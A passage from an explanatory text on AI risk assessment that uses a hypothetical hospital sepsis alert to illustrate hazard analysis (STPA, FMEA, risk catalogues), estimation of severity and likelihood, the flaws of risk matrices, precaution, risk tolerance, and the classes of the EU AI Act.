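5. It looks for the causes and writes a constraint to prevent each unsafe action.

For the action "the nurse calls the doctor", the first way covers a nurse who might not call, having dismissed a true alert after a run of false ones. In the second, the nurse might call needlessly, and the doctor leaves a sicker patient to answer. In the third, the nurse may call late after waiting for a second alert to confirm the first. The fourth suits continuing actions such as treatment. A doctor might stop antibiotics too soon because the score has dropped, when it dropped only because a painkiller lowered the patient's temperature. One constraint might be that the software must always show when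 it last received data.

Unlike FMEA, STPA does not involve estimating likelihood. The team cannot drop a hazard by guessing that it is rare, but it also gets no ranking and has to decide separately where to start. A greater difficulty is that the analysis depends on which losses the team lists in the first step. Engineers developed STPA for technologies such as aircraft, where people agree on what counts as unsafe, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that such agreement is often missing for AI. If the hospital lists only avoidable deaths, the analysis will not lead it to consider nurses losing their skills or patients receiving needless antibiotics. The questionnaires can help, because a fundamental rights assessment supplies losses that engineers might not think to include.

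An STPA analysis can also start too late. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of STPA's use on machine-learning systems, found that most studies covered only operation after deployment. Its proposed extension, DeepSTPA, applies the same analysis to data collection and training. At the hospital, the team would then also examine how the developer decided which past patients had sepsis.

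These analyses need not take long. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the lead researcher applied both methods to the development of text-to-image systems and spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. By contrast, two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this is a judgement made in hindsight. It is also unclear how many AI developers use either method. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers found that both could help in principle, but left it unclear whether anyone had used them in practice.

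A third approach is to start from a ready-made list. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, compiled hazards from the research literature for developers to check while they build a system. They use "hazard" more narrowly than this account does, for a root cause that stops an AI system from doing what it should. They classify each one in three ways:

- The life-cycle stage, from scoping to maintenance, indicates when to deal with it.
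- The mode indicates how. Developers can measure a technical hazard such as overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely), while socio-technical hazards such as discrimination also need human judgement. Procedural hazards, such as a poor choice of model, may need a written justification.
- The level indicates who should act. Developers handle problems within the AI system, and a wider group including domain experts handles those in the whole application.

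The first hazard on the list is an inadequate specification of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. To check for it, a hospital would ask the developer which wards and age groups the alert was meant for. Using the list reveals causes that no one on the ward could observe, but it misses any hazard not listed, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledged that their first version mainly covered deep neural networks.

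Later collections are much larger. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from published frameworks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used a later version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. A hospital team is unlikely to work through 1,725 entries, so a collection this large is more useful for checking a finished list for missing categories.

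The table lists ten hazards of the sepsis alert, with the people each would harm and a tool likely to reveal it. A good team could find many of these hazards in other ways.

| Hazard | Who comes to harm | Likely route to finding it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a case and staff take its silence as reassurance | The patient and their family | System description, ALTAI on over-reliance |
| Staff learn to ignore alerts because most are false | Patients with true alerts | STPA |
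| A false alarm leads to needless antibiotics | The treated patient, and later patients with resistant infections | UNESCO's affected parties |
| The software misses older patients without a fever more often | Older patients | Fundamental rights assessment |
| Nurses change how they record readings | Future patients, whose scores become unreliable | ALTAI on training assumptions |
| Alerts arrive after the doctor has already acted | Patients whose sepsis nobody suspects | NIST's Map, DeepSTPA |
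| The data feed stops and the screen looks normal | Every monitored patient | FMEA, UNESCO's dependencies |
| New nurses never learn to recognise sepsis | Patients during an outage | ALTAI on de-skilling |
| Nurses answer alerts while other emergencies wait | Patients with other conditions | STPA, UNESCO's secondary parties |
| Managers discipline nurses for slow responses | Nurses | UNESCO's stakeholder plan |

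### How well people foresee harms

Recent studies suggest that people readily think of errors they could see for themselves and often overlook other risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot. About half of the participants read only a description of the use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe, and then described something that could go wrong. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of the answers and invented information in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, though both are common in reported incidents.

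The survey probably understates what people can foresee. It asked participants for only one problem, so they gave the first that came to mind. Most situations also put the participant in the role of the user, which made malicious users harder to imagine. Participants were unusually familiar with the technology, with 93% using generative AI. Those who didn't use it named data collection as a problem more often, which suggests that a team made up entirely of enthusiasts would miss some problems.

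Concrete stories appear to widen the range of harms people identify. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 participants to describe the possible benefits and harms of health AI systems. One group started immediately, a second first read short stories about the systems helping or harming people, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H is zero if every answer falls into one type and about 4.09 if the answers are spread equally across all 17.

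| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

In the group without stories, three types of harm made up 79.1% of the answers: reduced health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The difference between the groups is large, but entropy measures only the variety of answers, not whether the extra harms were plausible or important. Participants may also have repeated harms that the stories had just described. The sample was small, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

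Professionals also overlook some risks. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany published models, with those that researchers identified in the MIT repository and with 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' risks but 27% of the recorded harms. Each percentage is a share of the risks or harms in one source, so it doesn't measure what proportion of harms anyone foresaw. About 85% of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section had no substantive information in that section, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unfilled.

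Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after, half involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose at either time. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. This is weak evidence about whether companies foresee harms, because they have to disclose only what matters to investors and may leave out harms they foresee.

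Incident records are an imperfect way to judge predictions of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that reporting favours acute and newsworthy events over harms that are slow, private or widely accepted as normal. Newspapers might report a death after a missed sepsis alert, but almost certainly not a gradual loss of nursing skill, so someone who predicted only the death would score well against such records.

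There is less evidence on language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested them on real analyses built by engineers and researchers, and report that they completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. But comparing a model's output with a human analysis would not reveal a hazard that both had missed. Using a model also adds hazards to the assessment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such tools and found that someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description, and that a report could go out with unresolved errors. It seems sensible for the hospital's team to write its own list first and then ask a model for additions, so that the model's suggestions don't limit what people consider.

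### Harms that nobody lists

No method can prove that a list of harms is complete, so a long list may give false confidence, and the most dangerous harms may be those nobody foresees. Broad participation and repeated review are the usual remedies, but the evidence only partly supports the claim that they reduce the number of missed harms.

Participation helps when people know different things. Nurses know which alarms they ignore, laboratory staff know when a test is about to change, and patients know what it is like to wait. If two teams list hazards separately, a hospital can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Suppose one team lists 12 hazards and the other 10, with 8 on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10. If it also found 80% of all hazards, there are about 15 in total, and the two teams together have found 14 of them.

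That estimate assumes the teams don't overlook the same harms. If neither team includes anyone who thinks about misuse, their lists will overlap heavily and the gap will look small. This can happen even in a large group. In the survey by Li and colleagues, hundreds of people rarely named malicious use. So who the hospital invites and what it asks them matter more than how many people attend.

Repeated review works only for harms that people can see. If the software misses a patient who then dies, staff may attribute the death to the infection and never check the score. Organisations may also fail to update their lists after an incident. In the data from Allmendinger and colleagues, 1,049 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not previously disclosed. Companies disclosed the risk type by their next regular filing in only 99 of those cases, about 9%. They may have learned more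 internally than they told investors, but the figure gives little reason to assume that an incident leads to a better list.

If a patient's death reveals a hazard, even a prompt review comes too late for that patient. The hospital can reduce this risk by using the system on one ward first and keeping its usual checks for sepsis, so that fewer people are exposed while staff find the hazards missing from the list.

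## Estimating severity and likelihood when knowledge is incomplete

After listing hazards, an organization still has to decide which ones to address first. At the hospital with the sepsis alert, a stalled data feed and an ignored alarm could each lead to a patient's death, and the hospital may have money to deal with only some of its problems. It has to estimate how often each harm would happen and how bad it would be, often with data that someone else collected or with no data at all.

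Expected harm is the usual way to put the two estimates together. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write it as

R = Σ p(ω) · L(ω)

where ω is one possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the loss it causes. The assessor multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up the results. The "composite measure" in NIST's definition of risk leaves room for other ways to combine them.

### An estimate for the sepsis alert

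Suppose the hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 600 have sepsis. (All the figures for the alert are illustrative.) The alert caught 80% of cases in the developer's test, which would mean 120 missed cases a year. On the hospital's own wards it catches 60% and misses 240. If nurses and doctors notice 80% of the missed cases in time, 48 patients a year get treatment late, compared with 24 if the alert performed as well as it did in the developer's test.

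The 20% is a guess, because nobody has counted how often staff rescue a patient the alert missed. The true share might be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

| Patients treated late each year | Staff fail on 10% of misses | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert catches 80% (120 misses) | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Alert catches 60% (240 misses) | 24 | 48 | 96 |

The answer now ranges from 12 to 96. Uncertainty about the staff accounts for a factor of four and uncertainty about the alert for a factor of two, so the hospital would probably learn more by reviewing past missed cases than by retesting the software.

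Whether 48 late treatments are a reason to reject the alert depends on what would happen without it. Suppose that before the hospital installed the alert, staff treated 60 of the 600 patients late. If the developer's figure holds, the alert is an improvement across the whole range, since staff would treat at most 48 patients late. On the hospital's figure, it's an improvement only if staff treat fewer than a quarter of the 240 missed patients late, because a quarter of 240 is 60. Nobody has measured that share. At 10%, the alert would prevent 36 late treatments a year, and at 40% it would add 36.

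An alert could catch most cases and still make things worse. Unaided staff failed on only 10% of patients, but once the alert is running, they may be reassured when it doesn't go off. The patients it misses are probably also harder for people to recognise. A comparison that assumes staff stay as watchful as before would make the alert look better than it is.

The table also assumes that every patient who triggers an alert gets treatment in time. If the system catches 80% of cases, it raises 480 true alerts a year. If staff dismissed one in ten of these and treated those patients late, the central estimate would triple from 24 to 72. Leaving out one route to harm can change the estimate more than small errors in the inputs.

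### How bad is a late treatment?

Late treatment can lead to anything from a few more days in bed to death, so the hospital needs a probability and a weight for each outcome to use the formula. Suppose that of every ten patients treated late, one dies as a result, three suffer lasting organ damage and six recover after a longer stay, and that the hospital counts these outcomes as 10, 2 and 0.05 lost years of healthy life. Each patient treated late then loses an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.63 years, for a total loss of about 78 years across 48 late treatments. Better data could correct the probabilities, but the weight given to a lasting injury relative to a death is a value judgement.

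In UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, teams rate each harm in words rather than in a common unit. The scales come from human rights impact assessment, mainly the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, the severity of a harm depends on its gravity (which UNESCO also calls its scale), its scope and its remediability, meaning how far people can get back to where they were before the harm. UNESCO adapted its tables for gravity and remediability from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

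| Scale | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Catastrophic | Death, irreversible injury, loss of liberty, loss of welfare for whole groups, catastrophic harm to democracy or the rule of law, or harm to the biosphere or infrastructure |
| Gravity | Critical | Significant and lasting damage to dignity, autonomy, physical or mental integrity, community life, democracy or the legal order |
| Gravity | Serious | Temporary damage of the same kinds, or harm to the information environment |
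| Gravity | Moderate or minor | Harm that causes no such damage, even temporarily |
| Remediability | Very low | Possibly irreversible, such as death or long-term illness |
| Remediability | Low | People can overcome it, but with serious difficulty and enduring effects, such as economic loss or worsening health |
| Remediability | Medium | People can overcome it despite some difficulties, such as extra costs, stress or minor ailments |
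| Remediability | High | People can overcome it without any problem, such as time spent correcting information |

The team describes the scope of a harm without assigning it a level. It lists who or what the harm affects and how far, notes who is especially vulnerable, and describes the timescale as short-term, medium-term, long-term or intergenerational. It also records effects that build up over time, such as prejudice that gradually hardens. Likelihood has four levels: low (improbable), medium (possible), high (probable) and very high (highly probable). UNESCO suggests considering the incentives of users and developers, national laws, and how well users understand AI. For benefits, the team assesses significance, scope and likelihood, but not remediability.

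A single avoidable death from sepsis counts as catastrophic, because that level covers harm to "all or some" of the people affected, and the number of people is counted under scope. This protects small groups, whose harms could be overlooked in a total. The likelihood scale is harder to use because it has no numbers and no fixed unit. If 48 patients in 10,000 get late treatment, the chance for any one admission is about 0.5%, but the chance that it happens to at least one patient during the year is close to 100%, so two teams could rate the same harm at opposite ends of the scale.

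UNESCO acknowledges this weakness. It calls severity a relative concept that varies with the situation, the perspectives of those affected and the "arbitrary judgement of project teams", and encourages teams to justify each score at length. Readers can check these justifications, so they are probably more useful than the scores.

### What makes the numbers hard to get

NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk, and the estimate for the sepsis alert runs into all of them. Three help explain why the hospital has two different catch rates:

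- **Third-party components.** The developer and the hospital may measure different things. The developer might count any alert before the diagnosis as a success, while the hospital counts only those early enough to help.
- **Real-world settings.** Results from a laboratory or other controlled environment may differ from those in operation.
- **Stages of the life cycle.** The 60% might come from the alert's first months, and a later measurement could give another figure.

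The fourth difficulty is a lack of reliable metrics. NIST notes that institutions often develop their own metrics, which may reflect things unrelated to the harm. People can also oversimplify a metric, game it or rely on it in unexpected ways. For example, a hospital might track how fast nurses respond to alerts because the phones log it automatically, but nurses could improve that number by dismissing alerts unread. An average can also hide differences between groups. An overall catch rate of 60% could mean that the alert catches 70% of cases in one half of the patients and 50% in the other.

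The fifth difficulty is inscrutability, which arises when nobody can explain a system's outputs, when documentation is missing, or when the system is inherently uncertain. If the hospital can't find out why the alert misses patients, it can't tell whether next year's misses will resemble this year's. The sixth is keeping track of emergent risks. For instance, staff may gradually lose their skill at recognising sepsis, and would then catch a smaller share of the cases the alert misses.

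The last difficulty is finding a human baseline. NIST holds that managing the risks of a system that supports or replaces human work requires some baseline for comparison, but that setting one systematically is hard because AI systems and people carry out tasks differently. The hospital's figure of 60 late treatments is doubtful because some patients may have died of undiagnosed sepsis before the alert was introduced. The old system may therefore look safer than it was.

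According to NIST, a gap in measurement doesn't show that a risk is high or low. A supplier therefore can't cite the absence of recorded deaths as proof of safety if nobody was recording deaths, and a critic can't treat missing data as proof of danger.

### The trouble with risk matrices

When knowledge is incomplete, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version for AI that rates each from level 1 to level 5. Likelihood level 1 might mean a chance below 1%, and level 5 a chance above 90%. Severity might run from mild inconvenience to a death or a loss of more than $10 million. The assessor multiplies the two levels and deals first with the risks that score highest.

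On those levels, a 0.9% chance of a death and a one-in-a-million chance of a death both score 5, although the first is 9,000 times as likely. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this range compression. It finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Different users may also give opposite ratings to the same risk.

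Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example, based on a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably count as frequent, but the small one gets a "negligible" severity and a medium risk rating, while the large one gets a high risk rating. Over a week, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large spill.

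Such errors become systematic when more severe harms are less likely, as is often the case. Suppose severity and probability both run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each at 0.5, and probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A harm with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets the lowest rating because both values are below 0.5, though its expected harm is 0.14. A harm with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 gets a higher rating, though its expected harm is only 0.065. Here, every harm in the lowest cell has a larger expected harm than every harm rated above it. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because choosing at random would give better decisions.

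The underlying fault is that the levels are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying levels has no clear meaning. Krisper finds the same fault in the Risk Priority Number of failure mode and effects analysis. He also objects that easy detection can greatly lower this number without making the hazard less severe. If a team turned UNESCO's levels into numbers and multiplied them, the result would have the same problem with ordinal levels. It would also count irreversibility twice, since irreversibility raises gravity and lowers remediability.

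Krisper wants organisations to give up matrices altogether. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods for companies that aim to build AI with broad human-level abilities, strongly recommends them because they are easy to use and allow comparison of very different risks. It acknowledges that the results depend on how finely people divide up the risks. If the hospital split its 48 late treatments across 12 wards, for example, it would have 12 small risks in place of one large one. Where likelihood is too uncertain, the review suggests rating vulnerability instead.

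A third option is to repair the matrix, as *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) attempts for public warnings by basing the ratings on probabilistic forecasts. Cox doesn't reject matrices outright either, but advises using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind the ratings. A matrix can reasonably separate trivial risks from grave ones in a first meeting, but it's a poor way to rank risks of similar size or divide a budget. A hospital that has counts would lose information by using one.

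### Ranges, experts and worst cases

Krisper prefers Monte Carlo simulation, in which an analyst chooses a plausible range for each input and a computer draws thousands of random combinations. The analyst then compares the spread of results with the loss the organisation will accept. Suppose the alert's catch rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the staff's failure rate anywhere from 10% to 40%. The results range from 12 to 96 late treatments a year and average 45, which is better than the old 60. But there is about a 22% chance that the alert does worse than the old system, which the analyst could not tell from the average and range alone.

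The 22% is calculated as if the two inputs were independent. They may not be, since patients with unusual symptoms are hard for both software and staff to recognise. If the number of misses and the staff's failure rate rise and fall together perfectly, the chance of doing worse increases to one in three. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which is rarely justified. The assumption is harder to check in larger models, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with so little data.

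When there are no counts, experts have to estimate the ranges. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) names Cooke's method, SHELF and IDEA as ways to do this rigorously. Each is meant to produce a single probability distribution that represents what the experts currently believe. According to Jackson and colleagues, this takes time and an experienced facilitator, and few people know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Language models could stand in for some experts, but this is circular when the risk being assessed comes from the same kind of model.

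*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest exercises of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five severity levels within five years. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

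Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The results are still useful because they show differences that average severity hides. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The margins of error for these two estimates overlap.

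Worst-case reasoning avoids the need for exact probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that many models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results may be closer to a minimum estimate of harm. A minimum may be enough for choosing between two safeguards, but showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound. For the hospital, 96 is the worst case only within the assumed ranges. If staff stopped looking for sepsis altogether, all 240 missed patients might get treatment late. Someone still has to decide which bad conditions are worth considering, and that requires judging how likely they are.

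Sometimes no estimate is possible. For such cases, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, their guidance on catastrophic risks for users of the AI RMF, aim for steps that an organisation can at least document and others can check. An auditor could confirm, for instance, that a team had looked for possible misuse, although this would not show how large the risk is.

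### Estimates that change with the evidence

An early estimate matters less if the organisation keeps correcting it. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, Bayesian statistics treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as data arrive. Suppose the hospital's doctors believe that about 20% of the patients the alert misses are treated late, and hold this belief as firmly as if they had seen two late treatments in ten missed cases. The hospital then reviews 40 real misses and finds 14 late treatments. Adding these to the doctors' ten cases gives 16 late treatments in 50 misses, or 32%. With 240 misses a year, the hospital should expect about 77 late treatments, well above the 60 under the old system. If a beta distribution, the standard choice for a proportion, represents the doctors' belief, the probability that the alert does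 worse than the old system rises from 30% to about 86%.

Banerjee and Raju propose automating such revisions for a system in use. Their framework, CENTRY, treats risk as a set of hidden conditions in a system's data, hardware and model. It predicts how the system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, infers which component probably explains it, and chooses a correction. It then updates both its model of the system and its rule for choosing corrections.

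The worked example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It gives cautious answers 96% of the time, but now states confidently, without a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The surprise score is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5. CENTRY then estimates the probability of raised risk at 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. It disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that these steps will lower the probability for the data to about 2%.

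Banerjee and Raju assumed all of these inputs to illustrate the method and have not tested CENTRY on any AI system. They proved 28 theorems on questions such as how quickly the framework would detect a problem, but each holds only under stated conditions, such as accurate calibration or effective corrections. Nobody yet knows how often real systems meet these conditions.

The example also suggests practical problems. If 4% of normal answers are of the unusual kind, a service that gives 1,000 normal answers a day would raise about 40 false alarms daily. The surprise score measures departures from accepted behaviour, so it would stay low for a sepsis alert that had always missed older patients. Banerjee and Raju note that a predictable system can still be risky, and that CENTRY doesn't yet separate its estimates by demographic group. For now, the hospital would do better to review 40 cases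 by hand.

### Should unknown, irreversible harms count for more?

One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm. Supporters of precaution think that harms which are poorly understood and impossible to undo deserve more weight than their expected harm implies.

ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, whereas UNESCO follows the UN Guiding Principles in giving priority to the most severe harms and to those that delay would make impossible to remedy. In its chapter on the environment, the UNESCO Recommendation also calls for applying the precautionary principle when there is no adequate evidence that an AI application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify its use.

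Part of the case for precaution follows from an ordinary expected-value calculation, without giving harm extra weight, as long as the calculation includes the option to wait and learn more. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 over ten years and a 10% chance of causing permanent harm worth 80. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. But if a year of study would reveal which case is true, the organisation could wait and launch only if the system is beneficial. Waiting gives up one year of benefits and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Suppose instead that the harm builds up at 8 a year and stops when the organisation switches the system off. Launching now and withdrawing the system after a bad first year is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2, slightly more than waiting. Irreversibility strengthens the case for waiting because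 the organisation can't undo the harm once it discovers the mistake.

Critics of expected value argue that for some harms the calculation has no reliable inputs. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives an expected toll of one death, while a one-in-10,000 chance gives 100, and there may be no data to show which estimate is right. Some people therefore prefer fixed limits. Jackson and colleagues compare these limits to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable however well people manage them. They also describe a proposal to demand firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events and use probabilities for everything else.

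The main objection is that refusing a system can also cause irreversible harm. Patients die of sepsis without the alert, and a rule against irreversible harm doesn't help the hospital choose when both options could cause it. There is also no agreed size for the extra weight, and if it is large enough, any imaginable harm would block any system. Defenders of expected value add that if people think a death from a machine's error is worse than other deaths, the assessor can include that openly in L and let others dispute it.

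Precaution is most convincing when deploying a system could do much more harm than delaying it, and when waiting would provide useful information. If a system might permanently damage a water supply, and going without it would only inconvenience an operator, deployment should wait even if nobody can quantify the danger. The sepsis alert is different because delaying it also harms patients.

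## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the hospital accepts its estimate that staff will treat 48 patients late each year if they use the sepsis alert, compared with 60 if they don't. It still has to decide whether to use the alert, and different hospitals could decide differently based on the same figures.

A hospital that wants the fewest late treatments overall would adopt the alert, since 48 a year is fewer than 60. But suppose half of the 600 sepsis patients are elderly, and staff used to treat 30 patients in each age group late. If the alert catches 75% of cases among younger patients and 45% among older ones, it misses 75 younger and 165 older patients. Staff overlook one in five of these, so 15 younger and 33 older patients get treatment late. That is 15 fewer younger patients a year than before, but three more older ones. A hospital that refuses to make any group worse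 off would reject the alert or use it only for younger patients. In the simulation with uncertain inputs, the alert had about a 22% chance of doing worse than the old system, so a board that tolerates at most a 10% chance would wait for better evidence.

Reviewing more cases could change the 22%, but no amount of data could show that 10% is the right limit. The limit is the hospital's risk tolerance, and choosing it is a value judgement. Who makes that judgement matters because the hospital may save money with the alert while its patients bear the risk.

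### Limits in the three guidelines

Where no outside rules on risk apply, NIST says the organisation should define a "reasonable" risk tolerance, but gives no test for what is reasonable. It expects tolerances to differ with an organisation's priorities and resources, and to change over time. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the AI RMF and make opposite decisions about the same alert. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people haven't worked out how to specify a tolerance. These cases are likely to be the newest uses of AI, with which organisations have the least experience.

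The one exception to this freedom is NIST's rule that organisations should stop when a system's risks are unacceptable. The rule covers imminent significant harm, severe harm already happening and catastrophic risks. Organisations should also stop "in a safe manner", which can take planning. If nurses have come to rely on the alert, switching it off overnight could leave patients with neither the software nor the old routine of checks. The rule also covers development, so a company could have to stop work on a system it hasn't released.

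The weakness of this stop rule is that the organisation itself decides whether its risks are unacceptable and when it has managed them well enough to resume. A company under pressure to launch can endorse the rule and never find that it applies. But the rule still gives staff and outsiders a definite standard to appeal to. If a fault in the alert is killing patients and the hospital keeps the alert running, it can't plausibly claim to be following the AI RMF.

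In the HLEG Guidelines, the expert group set a different kind of limit. It accepted that teams will have to make trade-offs between requirements, but held that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other aims. If a team can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. This departs from the expected-harm calculation, in which a large enough benefit can outweigh any loss. Suppose a care home could prevent falls by filming residents in the bathroom. The calculation could justify the filming if it prevented enough falls, but under the Guidelines, if it violates the residents' dignity, the home should not do it however many falls it would prevent.

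One argument for absolute limits is that the organisation that wants to use a system usually estimates its benefits. If large benefits can override a right, the organisation could override it by exaggerating them. But people disagree about what violates dignity, and the expert group didn't list the uses it would rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had helped to draft "red lines" and that other members had insisted on removing the term. The final text raises concerns about uses such as citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them.

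UNESCO's Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and using the rating to decide how to treat them. For other uses, UNESCO says the chosen AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, not violate human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. A recruitment tool meant to judge a candidate's honesty from their face would fail the requirement for rigorous science, even if nobody had yet shown that it harmed anyone. UNESCO also says a human should have the final say when a decision is hard to reverse or concerns life and death.

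UNESCO allows limits on rights if they have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. It makes no such exception to its bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, but it doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government could describe face recognition across a whole city as targeted policing. The Recommendation is also voluntary, so it relies on governments to restrain themselves, including those most tempted to monitor their populations.

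### The EU AI Act's classes of risk

The EU's legislature took part of the decision away from individual organisations when it passed the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four classes and attaches legal duties to them. Dhiman notes that fines can reach 7% of a company's global turnover. Most of the examples in the table come from *AI Act*, an overview on the European Commission's website.

| Class | Examples | What follows |
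|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way |
| High-risk | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans, robot-assisted surgery | Allowed if the provider and deployer meet detailed requirements |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
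| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | No specific duties under these classes |

Two of the nine prohibited practices are in the table. Six others are harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, scraping images from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases, sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected characteristics, and identifying people at a distance in real time in public places for the police. The ninth, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

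The prohibitions are narrower than they first appear. The ban on predicting crime applies only when the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may identify people in real time for some purposes, such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, usually with prior approval from a court or another independent authority. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislature therefore weighed benefits against rights in advance and wrote the result into law, so a city police force can't reopen the question by producing a favourable estimate. UNESCO's ban on mass surveillance has no such exceptions, but no court can enforce it.

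A system can count as high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law, which covers AI that is a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. In one of Dhiman's examples, software that sorts medical scans by urgency is high-risk because it is a medical device. The sepsis alert would probably qualify for the same reason.

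The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and marketing. The same language model could be unregulated when it summarises novels but high-risk when a company sells it to rank job applicants.

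Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it before sale. The exception never covers systems that profile individuals, which means using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour, so most software that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

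### Article 9 step by step

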